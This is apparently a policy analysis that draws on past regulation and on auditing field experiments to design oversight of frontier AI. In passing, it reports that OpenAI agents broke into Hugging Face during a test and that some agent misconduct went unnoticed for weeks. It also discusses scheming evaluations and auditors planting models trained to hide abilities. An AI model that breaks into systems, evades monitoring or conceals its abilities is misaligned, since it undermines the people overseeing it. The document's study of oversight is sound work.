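In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug effective against infections, in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. American law required no safety tests, and selling a toxic drug was legal. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

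The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it.

According to the FDA, a bill to replace the old law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it in 1938. Companies then had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

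In 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was soon on the market in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, refused to approve it on the thin evidence she had, despite heavy pressure from the company. A year later, foreign officials linked the drug to severe birth defects. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports thousands of cases worldwide and 17 in the United States. The law still had a gap that had let the company give the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge.

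The thalidomide case is the best historical evidence for giving a regulator the power to withhold approval before anyone knows what the danger will be. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, asked for better data without having to predict the birth defects, and other countries discovered the harm while she waited. But the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, sees no reason to think the FDA wouldn't eventually have approved the drug, so Americans may have been protected partly by luck and Kelsey's stubbornness.

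In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance of new drugs and required the FDA to approve each one before it could go on sale. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

### The cost of the 1962 law

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law did consumers more harm than good. The number of new chemical entities, or drugs with a formula not previously sold, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman modeled the years before the law, mainly using the size of the drug market, and predicted about 41 new drugs a year if the law hadn't changed. He attributed the whole difference to the law. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless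 ones, and that the net cost was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This estimate leaves out the law's effects on safety, so it covers only part of the law's overall effect.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman attributed to regulation everything his model couldn't explain. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, and advances in science might have made companies test more thoroughly anyway. Doctors and companies had also become more cautious after thalidomide. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whom they quote, thought this caution would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

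Britain is a useful check because its drug companies were similar but worked under different rules. In figures that Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If everything except regulation affected both countries equally, the American rules more than halved the number of new drugs. Caution after thalidomide is unlikely to explain this gap, since Britain approved the drug and had far more victims. The American law therefore probably delayed or prevented many useful medicines, though perhaps fewer than Peltzman thought.

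A licensing system for AI could do the same kind of harm. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that a regulator needs a fast route for urgent cases. The regulator also needs enough staff. Complaints about slow drug approval faded after 1992, when companies began paying fees for reviews and the FDA committed itself to performance goals. Congress could include similar fees in an AI licensing law from the start.

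### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, had no way to share the warning with other airlines. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, reports in *Safety through confidentiality* that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

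The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots were unwilling to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement powers over pilots, to run the system. Since April 1976 it has worked like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic reports a mistake or hazard to NASA.
2. At least two analysts read the report, and NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent dangers.
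3. NASA removes anything that identifies the person and shares the lessons through a public database and a newsletter.
4. The FAA protects people who report from some penalties, but not if they committed a crime, broke rules deliberately or had an accident.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 94,302 reports in 2017, and about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking. It's much harder to show how many crashes the system has prevented than to show that people use it. NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, so a rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report it.

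Records of near misses also help prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The radio station WFDD reports that investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told FlightGlobal that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time". The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA also failed to act on concerns raised by local controllers.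 OpenAI made a similar mistake in June 2026, when it had an alert about its agents but let the test continue.

The main lesson for AI is that the body receiving confidential reports shouldn't also punish companies. CAISI could receive such reports today because it can't fine anyone. But the SAFE AI Act would let it limit how fast companies' models improve, which might make employees less willing to confide in it.

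Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many, but a report about a thousand misbehaving AI agents would point to one of a few companies. Anonymity could still protect the employee who sent the report. Serious incidents probably need a separate, compulsory system like the one Britain introduced for aviation in 1976, which Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* describes.

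### The nuclear industry's own inspectorate

A failure at a nuclear plant can expose a whole region to radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already oversaw American plants in the 1970s, and it had a warning of this danger in 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant started a fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. According to the NRC, the fire nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment.

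In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, former industry executive Wallace (2011) blames human error as well as faulty equipment and design. Within months, the power companies founded INPO to evaluate plants, train staff, analyse problems and help struggling plants.

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The blogger Devanney attributes INPO's power to insurance. Under a federal law, the plants effectively insure one another against a major accident, and a plant outside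 INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The United States has also had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation before that accident. At one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, the roughly 4,500 since then would have produced about 11. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but some improvement seems likely. It's unclear how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes.

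Here too, stricter safety rules may have held back the industry. By Wallace's count, companies cancelled 100 new plants after the accident, and the country issued no new licence for 32 years. Critics of regulation blame the stricter rules. Others reply that construction costs were already rising before 1979, and that high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand would have stopped many of the plants anyway.

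AI companies have weaker reasons to police one another than nuclear power companies did. Most power companies had their own territories, so they lost little by helping another company run its reactors safely. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and an accident at one might benefit the others. Newcomers may also choose not to join an industry safety body. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined the supplier programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

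Congress could create a shared interest by making frontier developers jointly pay for any catastrophe that one of them causes. A government regulator would still be necessary. When a presidential commission considered an industry safety body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Auditing after Enron

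Investors can't check a company's accounts themselves, so American law has long required listed companies to hire an outside auditor. Before 2002, accounting firms largely regulated themselves by reviewing one another's work. Enron, an energy trading company, hid its debts in partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Around the time of the collapse, a rival firm reviewed Andersen's quality controls and found them adequate.

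An accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom helped get the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through Congress in July 2002. The Act created a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to independent directors, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts.

The effect on fraud is hard to measure. Researchers can count how often companies correct their accounts, but a stricter inspector may increase that number by exposing errors that would have stayed hidden. The costs were easier to see, especially at small companies, and Congress later exempted many of them from part of the Act.

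Illinois' AI law includes only some of these protections. A developer's executives can still choose its auditor, and no public body inspects the auditor's work. The clean review that Andersen received from another auditor suggests that AI auditors shouldn't be left to check one another.

### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues add two cases in which companies knew about a danger and hid it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming accurately while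 the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases are a good argument for giving outsiders access to what companies know. Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives as the companies in these cases, and several AI companies have published worrying results about their own models.

The third case, the internet, is about timing. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and by 1976 researchers were already documenting computer crime and calling for better security. In 1988 a student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, that infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses in the network's design remained.

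*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) presents the early internet as a success for light rules and self-regulation. That account could be right despite the internet's security problems, since the same openness may have caused those problems and made the internet valuable. Nobody can know whether a safer design would have spread as widely.

### Why the rules came after disasters

In the four main industries, the new law or regulatory body followed a disaster or scandal, and a warning had usually come before that.

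| New law or body | Earlier warning | Disaster | Delay after the disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1938 drug law | Bill in Congress for five years | Poisonings, autumn 1937 | About 8 months |
| 1962 drug law | Senate hearings from 1959 | Thalidomide, linked to birth defects in autumn 1961 | About a year |
| Aviation reporting system | United's near miss, six weeks before | TWA crash, December 1974 | 16 months |
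| INPO | Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Within months |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Regulators' attempt to limit auditors' consulting work, 2000 | Enron, December 2001 | About 8 months |

Aviation is a partial exception. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that aviation leaders championed the first federal safety law in 1926 because they believed aeroplanes couldn't reach their commercial potential without it. But standards rose significantly only after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

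This pattern shows that disasters move legislators to act, but not that legislators were wrong to wait. The country recovered from each disaster and improved its rules. Waiting for a disaster is a bad plan for AI only if the first one could be much larger, or much harder to reverse, than those in the table. If most AI harms turn out to resemble accounting fraud or plane crashes, the same history supports correcting mistakes as they appear.

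A disaster also tends to push through whatever bill is ready, even if the bill deals with a different problem. The 1962 drug bill grew out of hearings about high prices and useless medicines. Thalidomide was a safety failure, but it got the bill passed, and the resulting law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Anyone who wants sensible AI laws has reason to draft them carefully now, even if Congress won't pass them until something goes badly wrong.

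### Problems with historical comparisons

These industries are well known partly because of their disasters. Where early rules prevented a disaster, there is no memorable event to study, and few historians write about officials who restricted something harmless. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to look for lessons but can't show how often early regulation helps.

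We also can't observe what would have happened without a given rule. Even for the 1962 drug law, with years of figures and Britain as a comparison, economists disagreed about the cause of the decline. History can show that a mechanism is workable, and sometimes how it fails. For example, pilots reported their mistakes to NASA but not to the FAA. It can't tell us how much the same mechanism would reduce the risks of AI, which differs from the older industries in several ways:

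- A drug has a stated use, and a trial can test it for that use. A frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never considered.
- Models change quickly. The 1962 law generally gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug, and in that time an AI developer may replace the model under review.
- Software is easy to copy. Inspectors recovered almost 98% of Massengill's elixir, but nobody could do that with a model the public had downloaded.
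- There are only a few frontier developers. A regulator could inspect all of them, but would have much less experience to learn from than aviation gets from millions of flights.
- Researchers have no agreed measure of AI safety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints or airworthiness standards.

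*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that AI, unlike aviation software, can be dangerous while it is still in development. Other industries do regulate that stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that an American company needs a special certificate to test-fly a new aircraft and a permit to build a test reactor. The paper considers toxic chemicals and biological agents a closer match for AI, because accidents with aircraft and test reactors usually stay local. OpenAI needed no such permission for the July 2026 test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

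## Field experiments on inspection and auditing

The best causal evidence that outside checks change what companies do comes from studies in factories and other workplaces where researchers chose at random which firms faced a stricter check. Because the choice was random, any later difference between those firms and similar ones that didn't face it probably comes from the check. The 1962 drug law doesn't allow this comparison, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Nobody seems to have run a study of this kind on AI developers.

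### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state pollution regulator every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing the results.

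The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, spent two years under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
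4. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% of readings above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms signing up.

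About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect the estimate a lot, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

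The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, against plants slightly over the limit, but it used or threatened them in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a plant risked a harsh penalty. An accurate audit might change behaviour much less at an AI company that faces a maximum fine of $1 million.

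The experiment tested the four measures as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. They think the measures depend on one another. For example, an auditor who expects repeat checks still has a reason to please the plant if the plant decides whether to rehire the auditor.

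### Workplace inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces. Injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Levine (2012), testifying to Congress under the same title, said there was evidence that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years.

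The team measured injuries by workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so a workplace can look more dangerous after a visit. AI regulators will face the same problem with incident reports.

The estimated effect on employment was +2.7%, with a range of −0.5% to +5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was much wider, −8.4% to +8.8%, so a substantial loss could have gone undetected.

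The word "randomized" in the title needs a qualification. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator randomly selected, so they constructed the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme that used a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries at inspected workplaces fell by about 4% over the year of the inspection and the next three. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the inspections had no significant effect on business.

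*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger fall in injuries, of 9% over five years. The simpler comparison, which gave the 4% figure, may understate the effect because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. But the team had registered the plan for that comparison in advance, so the 4% figure deserves more weight. Inspections probably prevent injuries, though perhaps fewer than the California study suggests.

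### Choosing what to inspect

More inspection doesn't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the Gujarat regulator agreed to double its inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already concentrated on the plants they suspected most, visiting some as often as ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. The researchers estimate from a model that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

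American inspectors seem to have chosen workplaces less well. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits were likely to prevent the most. They explain that the agency tends to choose workplaces with bad injury records, which may not be the most dangerous ones today or the ones most likely to improve.

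A regulator could inspect every frontier developer, but it would still have to choose among thousands of training runs, tests and internal uses. It should let inspectors follow their suspicions and also have them check some work at random. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and some of its agents' misconduct went unnoticed for weeks. If the company decides what the auditor may look at, the audit loses the advantages of both targeted and random checks.

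### What an AI audit examines

An AI auditor can look at four things:

- the model, by testing whether it has dangerous abilities or disobeys instructions;
- the safeguards, by attacking the filters and monitors to see how often they fail;
- security, by checking who could copy the model's weights or use an unreleased model;
- compliance, by checking whether the company followed its own framework, for instance by running the promised tests before a launch.

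The access an auditor needs depends on what is being audited. An auditor can check compliance largely from internal reports, records of decisions and interviews. Testing a monitor requires logs and a way to run attacks, and a serious test of a model may require a version that doesn't refuse requests. Gomez and colleagues note that deeper access gives better assurance but increases the risk of leaks. Their options for reducing that risk include tiers of access, time limits and a "clean room" where auditors can study material without taking it away.

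The four assurance levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would show how much an audit can establish. An audit at the lowest level might find that a company forgot a test, but only the highest level is meant to catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. The organisation behind the proposal, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), isn't neutral on whether audits are worthwhile. It wants them to be compulsory for all frontier developers, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

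### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their internal work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk staff. They can't see customer data or privileged legal advice, and they don't normally see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories the two agreed on beforehand. METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Redactions still removed a lot from METR's report on its work there between August and October.

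Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm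 a statement. thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which gives them the least independence even though the field badly needs more of them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

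Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. A legal right to speak to evaluators would help, as long as it specified what information employees could share.

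### Who chooses and pays

In Gujarat, a plant could buy a favourable report because the auditor wanted repeat business. AI evaluators face a milder version of this problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. METR felt this pressure even when it investigated the Hugging Face breach without a fee, so paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't remove it if companies still chose the auditors.

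Some evaluators also face financial pressure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

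California's expert panel proposed in November that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend its own licensing law, according to the Transparency Coalition. The California panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, which is close to the first part of the Gujarat experiment. This would be unusual, since in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

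The panel was less bold about payment. It suggested funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. This assumes the companies will keep paying auditors, and the surcharge would make audits more expensive. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common pool, would follow the experiment more closely.

Choosing auditors also gives the state power over companies. A hostile governor or president could send a harsh auditor to one company and a lenient one to its rival. A random draw from a list of licensed auditors would reduce that risk.

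The regulator also needs to see what the auditor finds, because even an honest auditor is of limited use to a regulator who can't read the important pages. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant. CalMatters' account of the California proposals doesn't mention a duty to give the state unredacted findings, and in Illinois the state's copy may be redacted too.

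### Too few auditors, too many secrets

Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. For outside evaluations, AI companies rely on a handful of small organisations, most of them nonprofits. Choosing at random among four or five evaluators would do little to stop a company from getting to know its auditor.

A review the size of Apollo's takes 24 person-months of work. If ten developers each had two such reviews a year, the work would occupy about 40 specialists full-time. Finding that many is achievable, but AI companies want to hire the same people.

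Secrecy makes the shortage of auditors worse. A plant's pollution readings are of little use to its competitors, but an evaluator who has watched one AI company train a model could help a rival. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave fewer auditors available for each assignment and make it harder to compare companies.

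For the same reasons, the studies are little help in estimating what AI audits would cost. A federal workplace inspection cost the agency about $3,400, and the employer usually kept operating. An AI audit could delay a launch worth far more.

### Safety has no agreed meter

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because the auditor and the engineering college measured the same pollutants in the same way, so if their readings differed widely, one of them was probably wrong. AI evaluators have no equivalent measuring tool. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test settings.

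Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly work against people's wishes. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Researchers who design such tests reply that an extreme scenario can still show what a model is capable of. That is a fair defence of the tests as research, but an auditor needs to know how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use.

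A bonus for accuracy could backfire if accuracy is judged by whether different teams' results agree. Two teams that use the same weak test and both miss a dangerous ability would earn the bonus, while a more skilful team that found the ability would appear inaccurate.

Some audit questions have clear answers. A second team can check whether a company ran a test before launch, whether its monitor covered every training run, and how many people could copy the weights. Regulators could start repeat checks on these points now. A second team can repeat a test of the model itself only if the company keeps an unchanged copy, which a regulator would have to require in advance.

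### An experiment on AI auditors

Frontier developers are too few to split between two systems in an experiment. But each company has many safeguards and procedures to audit, and a regulator could randomise audits across those instead.

Suppose California randomly divided several hundred checks at ten companies into two groups. For one group, the company would choose and pay the auditor. For the other, the state would draw a licensed auditor at random, pay them from a common pool and have another team repeat a fifth of the work. To find out which auditors reported accurately, the organisers would plant known faults in isolated test systems, such as a monitor that ignored certain jobs or a model that researchers had trained to hide an ability. They could count how often auditors in each group passed a faulty system.

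In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell from about 29% of readings to 5%. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 40 planted faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. If false passes fell only from 29% to 17%, each group would need about 190. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, and checks at the same company probably wouldn't be, so the real numbers would be higher.

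Planted faults would show whether auditors miss problems or hide them, but not whether companies become safer. If an audit revealed a weak monitor, the company would presumably fix it everywhere, including in the other group, and the difference between the groups would disappear. The state could instead randomise when each company's audits begin and compare serious incidents before and after. With only ten companies, this comparison would detect only a very large effect.
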